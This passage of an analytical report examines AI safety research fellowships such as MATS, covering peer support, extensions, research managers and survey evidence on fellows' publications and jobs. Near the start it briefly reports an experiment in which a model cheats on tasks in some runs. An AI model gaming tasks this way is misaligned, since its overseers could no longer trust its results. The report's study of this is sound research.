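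On Wednesday of the second week, the model has cheated in about 1% of the runs of every version. Under the stopping rule, Oskar should drop the question. But the mentor points out that the tasks gave the model hardly any reason to cheat, so the experiment couldn't have shown much. They agree that Oskar will spend two more days on ten new tasks that give the model more reason to cheat, with the same five-point threshold.

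The model cheats more often on the new tasks, but at the same rate whether or not they show signs of being a test. On Monday of week three, with eight weeks left, Oskar starts on a question from the mentor's list. If he hadn't written down his reasons for stopping until a plan due halfway through the fellowship, he would have had five weeks left.

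## What do peers add to supervision?

Another fellow might have spotted the flaw in Oskar's experiment before his mentor did. Anyone who had seen scores change after rewording test questions would have known to ask about it, and Oskar could have described his plan to them over lunch. Fellows see their mentors for an hour or two a week and their research managers for about half an hour. In most programs, they spend much of the remaining time in an office full of other fellows.

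Peers are well placed to give each other quick criticism and technical help, and to check whether they followed through on their plans. They are much worse at judging a research direction that nobody in the group knows well. LASR Labs tells applicants that learning to recognize promising projects "often takes many years", and few fellows have that much experience.

| Form of peer support | What it can take over | What it leaves to others |
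|---|---|---|
| Shared office | Quick criticism, small technical questions, news of who is working on what | Regular checks, since nobody has to ask |
| Pair or team on one project | Technical help and daily accountability | An outside view of the project |
| Stream meeting | Criticism from people who know the research area | Doubts about the mentor's whole agenda |
| Work-in-progress session | Reactions to a plan or draft, and a date to have one ready | Detailed technical checks and the final decision |
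| Short talk | Practice in explaining the work, and finding people with related interests | Thorough criticism |
| Organized discussion group | Background knowledge and arguments about how research reduces risk | Help with the fellow's own project |

### Talk in a shared office

Fellows at MATS share an office, meals and housing during the main phase. One fellow from Summer 2023 told Rocket and colleagues that the cohort talked about its research all day, and that people would say an approach wouldn't work or suggest a paper to read. The fellow guessed that this had improved their ability to revise research ideas "perhaps by a factor of 3". That number is one person's impression, but the effect could plausibly be large, because a fellow who hears an objection at lunch can try a second version of an idea, and perhaps a third, before the next mentor meeting.

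*MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice* gives a more concrete example. It is an account of the early 2026 program by beyarkay, the fellow who presented experiments to mentors every Thursday. By beyarkay's estimate, chance conversations at dinner prevented two dead ends. Both ideas were good, but other researchers were already pursuing them and hadn't published yet. The fellows at dinner could help without having better research judgment than beyarkay because they knew about this unpublished work.

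The quality of peer criticism depends on who else is in the office. MATS reports that 52% of the final presentations in Winter 2023-24 featured interpretability research, so a fellow in that field could ask about half the cohort for help, while one with an unusual topic might have had nobody to ask.

Peers may also be too kind. One fellow that winter asked the Community Manager whether to be positive or realistic when discussing other fellows' projects. Mentors have less reason to wonder, because criticizing the project is part of their job and they have less to lose from giving an honest opinion than two fellows who eat together every day.

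Working near other people also creates some accountability, though it can push fellows too hard. beyarkay usually worked from around nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and believed most other fellows kept similar hours. Most of the fellows who discussed this after beyarkay published it disagreed, saying those hours were longer than average. In the winter 2023-24 survey, when many fellows lived and worked on the same campus, 44 thought their work-life balance was appropriate, eight thought they had worked too much, and four thought they had worked too little.

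Remote fellows miss most of this. MATS strongly encourages people to attend in person because it considers daily contact with the cohort a core part of the program. Remote fellows in Winter 2023-24 reported smaller increases in professional contacts, but there were only a few remote fellows, and contacts are a poor measure of how much someone's research improved.

### Partners, teams and streams

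A fellow can still hide a stalled project in a shared office, but it is much harder to hide it from a partner. If Marta had been training her probe with someone else, that person would have known about all 14 runs and might have asked what they were for. According to MATS, some project teams in the stream led by Anthropic researchers hold daily standups without their mentors. In these short meetings, people typically report what they did, what they will do next and what is in their way. A problem can come up within a day, although the primary mentor still makes the main decisions at key milestones.

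A partner is less useful for deciding whether to quit, because someone who has spent two weeks on the same 14 runs probably wants them to succeed too. The pairs in Nanda's sprint have this problem, which is one reason it helps that Nanda judges the results from outside.

LASR Labs advertises "group accountability" and the rigor that three or four people can bring to one project. Both claims are plausible, since one team member can rerun another's analysis while a third checks the data. Recent LASR teams had three papers in the main program of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. But each team also had an experienced supervisor and help from staff, so the papers don't show how much the teamwork contributed.

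Peers can help with technical problems even when they are on different projects. In Summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues noticed that coaches weren't responsible for debugging code or teaching software tools, and that only some mentors helped with these tasks. They considered making it easier for fellows to help each other. The need remained in the Spring 2024 extension, when some fellows told MATS they would have liked technical mentoring or pair programming, in which two people write code together.

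Fellows can't ask for help from someone they don't know about. During that extension, some fellows were building on a former fellow's research, but nobody introduced them to the former fellow at the start. MATS concluded that its research managers should make more of these introductions. Each one takes five minutes to write and might save the new fellows weeks.

Stream meetings let several fellows learn from the same hour of a mentor's time. According to MATS, everyone in one 2026 stream on monitoring AI agents for scheming works on the same project and joins two 60-minute calls a week. If the stream had four fellows, the mentor could instead use those two hours to meet each of them alone for 30 minutes. In the group calls, all four would hear every objection, including objections to work they might have to build on. But they would have less chance to discuss careers or admit to being lost.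 A group that a mentor has chosen for one agenda is also unlikely to conclude that the agenda is wrong.

Some streams add people who are a few years ahead of the fellows. According to MATS, the fellow in a stream on modeling pandemic defenses also works with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group, who gives feedback about once a week. This takes little of the mentor's time, and someone with several years in the field can judge a research direction much better than another fellow can.

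### Scheduled feedback

Policy fellows may have more use for scheduled sessions, because other people can criticize a draft memo without learning a codebase first. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* promises work-in-progress meetings where fellows give each other feedback. In a group of six that discussed one project a week, each fellow would present twice in 12 weeks. That is too seldom to keep a project on schedule, but it gives the fellow two deadlines for having something to show.

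Peer sessions work better when the other participants know something about the subject. Pivotal describes its cohort as about 25 peers "working on adjacent problems", which is probably close to ideal because such peers know enough to follow the work but haven't all read the same papers.

MATS has held weekly lightning talks since at least 2023, but they are too short for much criticism. In Summer 2023, each fellow had five minutes. The talks mostly give fellows practice at speaking and let everyone learn who is interested in what, which can lead to useful conversations later.

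Fellows also help to grade the longer talks that end the main phase. In Winter 2023-24, fellows, alumni, staff and visiting researchers submitted an average of 15 evaluations per talk, and the average score was 86 out of 100. Alumni paid by MATS to grade the research plans gave a median of 76. Because the rubrics were different, the gap only weakly suggests that audiences grade more generously than paid graders. Comments on the talks arrive in the last week, too late to change the main phase of the project.

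Accountability needs the least expertise, so it may be the easiest task to formally assign to peers. Rocket and colleagues suggested peer accountability structures in 2023. In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, whose individual onboarding plans name a peer accountability partner "where applicable". A partner doesn't need to understand a chapter to ask every Friday whether it is finished. Unlike a research manager, though, the partner can't move a deadline or find more computing power.

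### The strategy discussions

In Winter 2023-24, MATS tried to organize some of the conversation that fellows otherwise have by chance. For the first seven weeks, it randomly assigned everyone who didn't opt out to discussion groups on AI safety strategy. The groups met weekly for 60 to 90 minutes, with a reading list and a facilitator. Topics included how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing, and which government measures would reduce risk. Fellows need views on such questions to write a theory of change, so the discussions could have improved that part of the research plan, on which fellows had lost many points the previous summer.

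The discussion groups were a disappointment. The median fellow attended four of the seven, 51% would have preferred fewer, and another 5.7% would have preferred many fewer. Many wanted stronger facilitation from the MATS alumni and others who led the groups. One fellow found the conversation basic for anyone who already read LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety, and another wanted more technical readings.

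The discussions also took a lot of time. At half a day each, all seven would add up to about 28 hours, whereas the median fellow spent about 20 hours communicating with their mentor over the entire main phase.

Alignment 201, the course that the discussions replaced, had similar trouble. Rocket and colleagues report that about a quarter of the Summer 2023 trainees went to none of its four group meetings, and only around 15% went to all of them. Some mentors had told their fellows to give it low priority. Several of those who found the course valuable largely credited their facilitator's experience and insight, which fits the complaints from the winter. A group of newcomers discussing how hard alignment is needs someone who can tell when the group has gone wrong, and an inexperienced facilitator may not be able to.

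Informal talk avoids some of these problems. A fellow at lunch brings up their own project when stuck, picks someone who might know the answer, and leaves when the conversation stops being useful. The strategy groups had a set topic, a fixed time and randomly assigned members, and continued as deadlines approached. Two fellows told MATS that ordinary conversation would have covered some of the material anyway.

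But informal talk favors people who start conversations easily. One winter fellow met more of the cohort through the random discussion groups, and found them a good way to talk to people who said little about anything except AI safety. MATS kept the discussions because it still wanted to broaden fellows' knowledge of the field. For the next program, it decided to make them opt-in so they wouldn't take time from fellows who were unlikely to benefit. It also planned to hold more of them early in the program and give facilitators better guidance.

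### Do fellows value peers more than mentors?

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of it, and 72% said the same of mentorship, a difference of about seven people. Only 46% of alumni responded, and those who had stayed in touch with their cohort may have been more likely to do so.

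These figures combine two answers, so they don't show which part respondents valued most. Almost everyone could find peers significant even if few found them most valuable. In Winter 2023-24, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part, and about 31% named the cohort. Rocket and colleagues asked the previous cohort what share of the program's value came from their mentor, and 61% said at least half. That cohort was also among the alumni in the 2024 survey, so the ranking seems to depend a good deal on the question.

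Peers evidently matter a lot to fellows, but a program couldn't necessarily cut mentoring and rely on the cohort, because mentors largely determine who is in it. They set many of the selection tasks and choose the people they want, and many strong applicants presumably apply because of them. Mentors also affect the size of the cohort, since MATS found that its funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. Some of what peers tell each other comes from mentors too. A fellow who warns that a method won't work may have learned that from their own mentor.

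The ratings also cover much more than supervision. In the alumni survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, and some described contacts who still discussed research with them or asked for comments on drafts. One respondent said that independent research was lonely and that they would be less committed to the field without the community. These are excellent reasons to value a cohort, but they are little evidence of whether its members could have told a fellow in the second week that a research question was too big.

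Newcomers may benefit most from peers. Rocket and colleagues found that, among fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organization gave mentorship more of the credit. These fellows probably already knew many of the people and ideas that were new to the others. The cohort had only 60 fellows, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

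Fellows whose mentors were barely involved are more informative, and two of them described their experience to MATS in Winter 2023-24. One got enough mentorship from another fellow and a research manager and enjoyed the freedom, but still thought that more involvement from the mentor could have been useful. The other worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met with the mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to give updates. This fellow did the project "mostly alone with the help of others", some of whom the mentor had introduced.

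## What changes when a fellowship is extended?

During an extension, it is no longer unusual for a fellow to work mostly alone. When MATS asked fellows from its spring 2024 extension for advice to the next group, their suggestions included having a plan for "potential mentor absence". Programs still expect extension fellows to finish papers and find jobs, though most have never done either in this field.

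### Why ten weeks is too short

Nearly all of the 2024 fellows stayed on because they wanted to continue their research. After ten weeks in Berkeley, they felt they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Their main phase ended on March 15, and the NeurIPS deadline was May 22, almost ten weeks later. Without an extension, a fellow aiming for that deadline would have had to write the paper unpaid or around another job.

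Publications matter to fellows because employers and grantmakers look for them. At the end of the Winter 2023-24 main phase, more than 60% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle. Many who stayed on said the extension was often the only time they produced work they could show to others. One of them, Sara Price, called it the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and collaborate with people in other streams.

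The 2024 extension lasted about four months. MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, starting about two weeks after the main phase. In January 2026, it estimated that extensions make up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the program, which is about right. If three-quarters of fellows follow a 12-week main phase with a 26-week extension, the average fellow spends 19.5 weeks in the extension, or 62% of the total. Most of the research time that MATS pays for therefore comes after mentors have reduced their involvement.

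### Who gets an extension?

Of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023-24, 50 applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36.

Outside funding may have mattered more than the mentor's endorsement or the research plan grade. Thirty fellows had Long-Term Future Fund grants and five others already had grants they could use, for a total of 35, one fewer than the 36 fellows MATS accepted. The two groups weren't necessarily the same people, and some fellows may have had money from Open Philanthropy, another funder. Still, MATS probably turned away few fellows who had outside funding. The research plan grade seems to have mattered less, since MATS wrote that it informed these decisions only "occasionally".

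MATS now funds extensions itself, covering a stipend, housing and computing. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted. According to MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* (2026), senior staff make the decisions, drawing on applications, mentor evaluations and a selection committee. This is easier on fellows because they no longer depend on a grantmaker's budget that season, but it also means they no longer have to convince a grantmaker outside the program that their research is worth funding.

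The same advertisement says the coordinator will "coordinate research managers and the selection committee", which leaves open whether research managers give the committee their opinion of each fellow.

Sources differ on what Pivotal's 70% extension figure measures. In November 2025, Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Harvard's notice for the same round, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, gives 70% as the share of extension applicants who received funding. By that measure, if 20 of 25 fellows applied, 14 would continue, or 56% of the cohort. By April 2026, Häberli and colleagues put the acceptance rate in the latest cohort at about 90%. Opportunity Desk (2026), a site that lists fellowships, gives 70% to 90% for recent cohorts and includes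 continued management among the benefits.

| Extension | Applicants accepted | Share of the whole cohort | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, spring 2024 | 72% | 57% | About 4 months |
| MATS, recent cohorts | About 80% | About 75% | 6 to 12 months |
| Pivotal, as of November 2025 | 70% | 70% or less | Up to 6 months |
| Pivotal, as of April 2026 | About 90% | Not stated | Up to 6 months |

If MATS accepts 80% of applicants for the extension and 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% of fellows must be applying, compared with 79% in 2024. The percentages are rounded and may describe different cohorts, but most fellows can now expect an extension that they once had to compete for.

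Extension cohorts at MATS have also grown, recently to 70 to 80 fellows, about twice as many as in 2024. If three-quarters of the 120 fellows in Summer 2026 extend, there will be 90. If research managers spend 90 minutes a week on each fellow, as Holmes did, 80 fellows take 120 hours a week, which is three full-time jobs before any other work. Because MATS runs three main phases a year and each extension lasts at least six months, one extension cohort is still at work when the next begins.

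### Who supervises the extension?

In spring 2024, mentors stayed involved but usually met fellows less often. MATS increased its London research management team to two full-time staff and offered research management to every fellow by default. About 16 fellows worked from a shared office at the London Initiative for Safe AI, four from a similar office in Berkeley, and 16 remotely. Two research managers could support the 16 fellows in London fairly easily. If they also covered everyone else, each had 18 fellows, which would take 27 hours a week at Holmes's rate.

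The research managers were more involved in projects than in the previous extension, particularly in preparing conference papers. Fellows also credited them with helping to choose and prioritize research directions and refine technical ideas. Much of that is the mentor's job in the main phase.

Suppose Marta, the invented fellow with the failing probe, gets her extension, and her mentor now meets her for half an hour every second Thursday. On the Friday after a meeting, her new probe stops working. Her next meeting is 13 days away, whereas in the main phase it would have been six. She can send a message, and a good mentor may answer it that evening. If she gets no answer, she and her research manager have to decide whether to spend two weeks fixing the probe or start on something else. The research manager's own experience of training probes therefore matters much more than it did in the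 main phase.

Some fellows also felt isolated, or missed the energy of working among the whole cohort. MATS concluded that research managers should give more explicit direction to junior fellows who were unsure what to ask for. Fellows also wanted more proactive contact, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". That is a danger when the mentor is busy, the fellow works from home, and the only regular meeting is with a research manager whose help the fellow doesn't know how to use.

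Technical problems were harder for research managers to solve. Fellows asked for resources on storing experimental results, managing software environments within a team, and training language models with reinforcement learning. They mostly worked these out by trial and error, which many accepted as a normal part of research.

MATS deliberately gave the 2024 extension almost no formal structure. Afterward it considered adding opening and closing events, regular exchanges about research, and soft milestones tied to conference deadlines. By May 2026, the extension had program milestones, a handbook and workshops, and MATS was hiring two program managers to run it and help with handovers between research managers. A fellow may therefore lose a familiar research manager just as the mentor becomes less available, and the new manager will need good notes to take over well.

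### What became of the 36 fellows?

MATS collected its evidence from two surveys and some interviews. Sixteen fellows, mostly based in London, answered a survey near the end of the extension. Eighteen took part in a follow-up about five months after it ended. Nobody had dropped out of the extension. Fellows split evenly among those whose output fell short of, met, or exceeded their original goals.

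MATS reports that 75% of fellows published their work in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. Its figure for peer-reviewed work is ambiguous. The summary says 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. Later, MATS gives 57% as the share of the total cohort that published a peer-reviewed paper. With 36 fellows, that means either about 15 people or about 20. Either would be a good result so soon after a first project, although "conference" may include workshops, which are usually easier to get into. The dates fellows worked toward included a workshop deadline a week after the NeurIPS one.

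The employment figures come from the 18 people in the follow-up. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. MATS also sorted the same people by type of work, and its percentages conflict. It puts 6% at technical safety organizations in one place and about 17% at established organizations in another. The following count is one way to make the figures add up to 18:

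| Situation in early December 2024 | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Established organization | 3 |
| Co-founded a new organization | 1 |
| Industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| No job | 3 |

The two sets of categories overlap, so the 61% and the 33% doing independent research can't be added together. Even if everyone in a PhD program or an organization worked full-time on safety, they would account for only eight of the 11. At least three were therefore probably independent researchers, some of whom were still looking for permanent positions, so "working full-time on AI safety" doesn't necessarily mean being hired by a safety organization.

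Half the cohort, 18 fellows, didn't take part in the follow-up. If all of them were working full-time on safety, the share of the cohort doing so would be 81%, and if none were, it would be 31%. Neither is likely, but MATS acknowledges that those who responded may not represent the rest. Fellows with good news may be more willing to answer, while those with jobs may be too busy.

MATS was worried about the three without jobs and said it had partly failed to prepare them for life after the program. Common problems were having no backup plan, struggling to move from supervised research into industry, and lacking technical skills or research experience. Research managers had encouraged fellows to think about careers, but MATS had no deliberate process for this. It proposed identifying fellows at risk early, for example because of visa problems, and giving everyone regular career coaching. Career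 planning may be where a research manager can help most during an extension, since discussing a second and third career option doesn't require knowledge of the fellow's experiments.

MATS says most fellows aimed to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but it found no clear case of someone who planned to and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and at least one of them was unemployed at the follow-up. One fellow did join a frontier lab, but in a technical job outside safety. Other plans worked out better. Two fellows began or continued PhDs as they had hoped, one co-founded Decode Research, and another joined a safety organization and thought this had "probably only happened because of MATS".

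MATS could compare plans with results only for people who had reported both, and at most 16 had stated their plans in the first survey. Five months is also a short time to get one of these jobs. Even so, many fellows seem to have planned on something that rarely happened. MATS's new Residency will take up to 30 people a year, and one of its tracks is open to alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", among others.

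### Did research managers help more in the extension?

MATS concluded that research management was more helpful in the extension than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to be more independent. That is believable. Fellows said their research managers held them accountable, supported them emotionally and helped them deal with their mentors, and one said his had helped him get from "crackpot ideas" to solid results.

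But fellows were comparing the London research managers' help with the help they had received in Berkeley, which may have come from different people and was for different work. A research manager can more easily help with writing a paper or applying for jobs than with choosing an experiment in an unfamiliar field. Most respondents to the first survey were also in London, where the research managers worked, although almost half the cohort was remote.

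The reduction in mentor contact makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Suppose a fellow meets a mentor for two hours a week and a research manager for half an hour. If the mentor cuts back to half an hour, the research manager's share of the fellow's supervision rises from 20% to 50%, even though the research manager's work hasn't changed. The fellow could truthfully say that research management has become more valuable while getting less than half as much supervision overall.

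MATS's finding is a good reason to keep research managers in an extension, but it is weak evidence that mentors can withdraw without loss, because MATS did not compare these fellows with others whose mentors stayed as involved as before. Some of the fellows were highly autonomous and needed little help from anyone. For the rest, the research manager may have been replacing mentoring they would rather have kept.

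### How much credit does the extension deserve?

MATS now describes its results more confidently. According to its May 2026 advertisement for a program manager, fellows typically have at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and have secured their next career step by the end of the extension. These steps can include safety positions at frontier AI companies, which would be a clear improvement on 2024. The advertisement gives no percentages.

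A survey that MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025 allows a rough check. *Where do MATS alumni go?* is part of the same unsigned analysis that compared research plan grades with mentors' ratings. It groups respondents by whether their latest cohort was a main phase or an extension. The table shows how many in each group reported a paper at a top conference.

| Main program | Main phase only | With extension |
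|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Summer 2024 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 12 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Total | 11 of 27 (41%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

Extension fellows did hardly any better, and fewer than half had the kind of paper that MATS now calls typical. The survey is weak evidence, though. Alumni chose whether to answer, the groups are tiny, and the last of these extensions had barely finished, if it had finished at all. (The same survey places all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at frontier labs, which is so hard to square with MATS's own follow-up that its job categories are probably unreliable.)

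Selection makes the extension's effect even harder to measure. MATS picks fellows whose mentors endorse them and whose projects are already going well, and many of them would have published something anyway. This should make the extension look more effective than it is. But some fellows skip the extension because a mentor or another employer has already hired them, and their success improves the results of the group that wasn't extended. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

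Fellows who narrowly missed an extension would make a better comparison group. In 2024 there were at most 14 unsuccessful applicants, too few for MATS to learn much from. With about 300 fellows a year, nearly all of whom apply, an 80% acceptance rate means more than 50 are turned down. A year later, MATS could ask those who came closest to being accepted what they had published, and compare them with the fellows it only just accepted.

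## What do fellows say they gain from research managers?

Counting fellows' papers and jobs can't show what a research manager added, because these also depend on the fellow, the mentor, the cohort and luck. MATS tried to find out by asking fellows. Its most detailed answers come from Winter 2023-24, the first main phase with research managers, when 56 of the 63 fellows completed the final survey.

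### The survey questions

MATS relied mainly on four measures:

- The recommendation score is the average answer, out of 10, to the question of how likely a fellow is to recommend research management to future fellows.
- The net promoter score (NPS) uses the same answers. It is the percentage of fellows who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.
- The grant equivalent is the sum of money that a fellow would have valued as much as all their meetings with the research manager.
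- Productive hours are the extra hours of useful work that a fellow attributes to those meetings over the ten weeks.

The NPS is the least intuitive of these. Suppose 52 fellows answer, and 22 give a 9 or 10, 20 give a 7 or 8, and 10 give a 6 or lower. The NPS is the 42% in the top group minus the 19% in the bottom group, or +23. It would be the same whether everyone in the middle group answered 7 or 8, but it would rise by almost six points if three of them changed from 8 to 9.

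The cutoffs also assume that people use the scale in the same way. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Drew, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reported the summer results on LessWrong. (This is the same report as the one by Rocket and colleagues, since Rocket Drew is the lead author.) In the comments, a mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to fellows they were excited about, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. In an NPS, those 7s and 8s count as neutral.

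Rocket and colleagues took the grant and hours questions from *Impact Report for Effective Altruism Coaching* (2020), Lynette Bye's review of her own coaching business. Her clients were researchers, executives and other professionals, a third of them at organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Answers in dollars and hours are easier to compare with the cost of a service than a score out of 10, but they are harder to give, because the fellow has to guess how ten weeks without a research manager would have gone. Bye described most of her clients' figures as estimates based on personal judgment, and wasn't sure how to interpret her NPS.

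### Well liked, but a small part of the program

Fellows gave research management an average recommendation score of 7.9 and a net promoter score of +23. The median fellow valued it at $1,000 and reported gaining ten productive hours and accomplishing 10% more than they would have without it. The means were higher, at $1,711, 21 hours and 14%.

MATS also asked fellows how much of the program's value came from research management. The median answer was a small portion, the second-lowest of four options. Seminars and workshops got the same rating, while mentorship and the office got higher ones.

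These answers are compatible. The recommendation question is about whether research management is worth having, and the other is about how much it matters relative to the rest of the program. A weekly half-hour meeting takes up just over 1% of a 40-hour week, so it can be an excellent use of time and still be a small part of the program. One fellow who called it a small portion also wrote, "I really wish I had a research manager during my PhD". Fellows can also recommend it without having to pay for it, since MATS pays the research managers.

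The other figures also suggest a modest benefit. $1,000 is about 8% of the $12,000 a fellow received over ten weeks at the winter stipend of $30 an hour, and ten hours is 2.5% of the program's 400 hours. The gain in hours may be smaller, because ten half-hour meetings take five hours and the survey question was unclear about whether to subtract them.

The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more with only 2.5% more productive hours. Both numbers are rough guesses, but fellows may also have used their existing hours better. If a research manager talks a fellow out of a pointless week-long experiment, the fellow accomplishes more without working any longer. Similarly, Bye's clients told Effective Altruism Coaching that they benefited from prioritization more than twice as often as they cited working more, and Bye thinks prioritization probably accounts for most of her impact.

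The grant answers fit this explanation. For fellows who reported extra productive hours, MATS calculated an average value of $160 per hour gained, more than five times the stipend rate. Some fellows who reported no extra hours also put a positive value on the meetings. They presumably valued benefits that the hours question doesn't measure, such as better decisions, less worry or career help.

### Who gains the most?

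The benefits were uneven. Fellows reported about 1,200 extra productive hours in total, with a median of ten. The lower half of the group, about 28 people, therefore gained at most 280 hours between them, while the other half gained at least 920, an average of about 33 hours each. A fellow deciding whether to see a research manager would probably care most about the median, but a program deciding whether to employ one should also consider the total, which comes mostly from the fellows who gain a lot.

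One fellow had been putting off decisions, and their research manager encouraged them to act and then checked that they had. Another found it useful to review each week what their group had achieved and what came next. A third said that hearing how fellows in earlier cohorts had experienced MATS helped them decide how to spend their own time there. Fellows with more serious problems, such as conflict within a group or the beginnings of burnout, gave the strongest praise.

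The experienced researcher who saw little use for the meetings had almost none of these problems. This fellow worked alone, so had no teammates to fall out with, and didn't feel they needed help staying on track. That is only one person, but it makes sense that someone who already knows how to run a project would gain less from help with it.

Fellows with busy mentors might gain more from research managers. When MATS surveyed alumni of its earlier cohorts, the mentors who had provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience, which left more gaps for somebody else to fill. But those cohorts took place before MATS introduced research managers in the main phase, so the survey can't show that research managers would have filled those gaps.

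Rocket and colleagues found what looks like more direct evidence in Summer 2023. Among fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who attributed less of the program's value to their mentor reported gaining more hours from Scholar Support. This could mean that coaching helps most when mentors provide the least. But the wording of the question creates part of this relationship, because a fellow who gets a lot from a coach has to give the mentor a smaller share of the credit, even if the mentor was just as helpful.

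### Could the mentor have given the same help?

In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend that time. Only 7% of fellows, or about four people, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support.

The other 93% weren't necessarily better off with a research manager, because some may have had mentors who would have given equally good help. For any such fellows, the research manager saved the mentor some time but didn't improve the support they received.

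The answers about Scholar Support the summer before were less one-sided. Among the fellows who had used it, 35% told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor could have provided little or none of its value, even with enough time. Half thought their mentor could have provided some of it, and 15% thought their mentor could have provided nearly all of it. More than half (55%) said their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if asked.

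The other 45% were more hopeful, so some fellows may never have asked for mentor time that was available. In those cases, a research manager might help most by telling the fellow to ask. Fellows can misjudge their mentors in either direction, but their guesses were close to mentors' own answers the following winter, when 57% of mentors thought they would probably not have spent the time.

One winter fellow considered a research manager's outside perspective very valuable. Even a willing mentor can't provide this, and it is particularly useful when the problem is the mentor's own plan.

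### Comparison with Scholar Support

The table compares research management with the optional coaching it replaced and with Bye's business. Effective Altruism Coaching gives its medians partly as changes since 2019, so the two medians in the last column are calculated from those changes.

| Measure | Research management, Winter 2023-24 | Scholar Support, Summer 2023 | Effective Altruism Coaching, 2020 review |
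|---|---|---|---|
| Average recommendation score | 7.9 | 7.9 | Not stated |
| NPS | +23 | +28 | +36 |
| What the grant would replace | All meetings in 10 weeks | All meetings in 8 weeks | Four sessions |
| Mean grant equivalent | $1,711 | $3,705 | $6,857 |
| Median grant equivalent | $1,000 | $750 | $1,000 |
| Mean productive hours gained | 21 in 10 weeks | 22 in 8 weeks | 25 in a month |
| Median productive hours gained | 10 in 10 weeks | 8 in 8 weeks | 20 in a month |
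| People answering the hours question | About 56 | About 30 | 57 |

The two MATS services look similar. Fellows gave them the same average score, and the median reported gain from each was one productive hour a week. The median grant equivalents are also close, at $100 a week for research management and $94 for Scholar Support. The difference in NPS is small enough that two or three winter fellows could have closed it by answering 9 instead of 8.

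Research management may have been the better service even though the two had equal median scores, because different kinds of fellows rated them. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows about Scholar Support only if they had attended at least one session, and those fellows had booked a session because they expected it to help. Research management went to nearly everyone by default, including people who wouldn't have asked for it. If the two services were equally helpful to any given fellow, research management should have had the lower scores.

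Whether Scholar Support or research management added more hours per fellow depends on missing survey answers. The total and average hours reported for Scholar Support imply that about 30 of the 49 people who used it answered the hours question. If the other 19 or so gained as much on average as those who answered, Scholar Support added about 2.2 hours a week per fellow, averaged across all 60 in the cohort, including those who never booked. If they gained nothing, it added only 1.4. The figure for research management is about 2.1.

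The winter figures have a smaller problem of the same kind. The reported sum and mean imply that about 56 fellows answered the grant question, but four or five of them had never met a research manager. They seem to have valued meetings they never had, presumably at zero. Leaving them out would raise the mean to a little over $1,800.

The cohorts also differed in mentors and length. MATS could have learned much more by randomly assigning fellows within the same cohort to one service or the other, although some mentors would have gone without reports.

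### How reliable are the answers?

The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. Every estimate compares what happened with what a fellow imagines would have happened otherwise. Offering research management to everyone makes this harder to fix, because hardly anyone goes without it. Bye faced a similar problem when a reader suggested comparing her clients with people she had no time to coach. She replied that she tried to accept everyone who was a good fit, so no comparable group existed.

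She had one way to check the estimates. Clients told Effective Altruism Coaching their total productive hours for a month before coaching and again afterward. These totals rose by an average of 28 hours, close to the 25 that clients directly credited to coaching. The match is somewhat reassuring, but only 24 people gave both totals, and the changes ranged from a loss of 40 hours to a gain of 130. Only two clients had tracked their time before and after coaching, so for the rest the check mostly compares two guesses by the same person.

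Fellows also gave their answers to the organization that provided the service. MATS could link survey answers to individuals in both cohorts, since it compared fellows' ratings of their own skills at the start and end of the program. It also decided on extensions. A fellow who found the weekly meetings useless might have softened their answer out of caution or because they liked their research manager. This probably raised the scores, though it is hard to guess by how much.

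A single high answer can distort the means. One fellow valued Scholar Support at $40,000 and, when asked, confirmed that this wasn't a typo. The fellow credited it with help in choosing a project, setting priorities, planning a career and getting through difficult periods. If 30 people answered the grant question, this answer alone added about $1,300 to the mean of $3,705. The fellow may have received that much value, in which case excluding the answer would understate the service's value. But a mean that depends so heavily on one person is weak evidence of what the next cohort will gain.

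Rocket and colleagues left some other extreme answers out of their graphs. One fellow reported a 1,000% improvement in mental health thanks to the community health service. Another reported going from no professional contacts to 999, because they now felt able to message anyone. Excluding these answers was reasonable, but no obvious rule would exclude 999 contacts and keep $40,000.

Between Bye's 2019 and 2020 reviews, the mean grant equivalent rose by 351% and the median by 25%. Answers in the later review ranged from $80 to $100,000, and one answer of $100,000 among 59 people adds about $1,700 to the mean.

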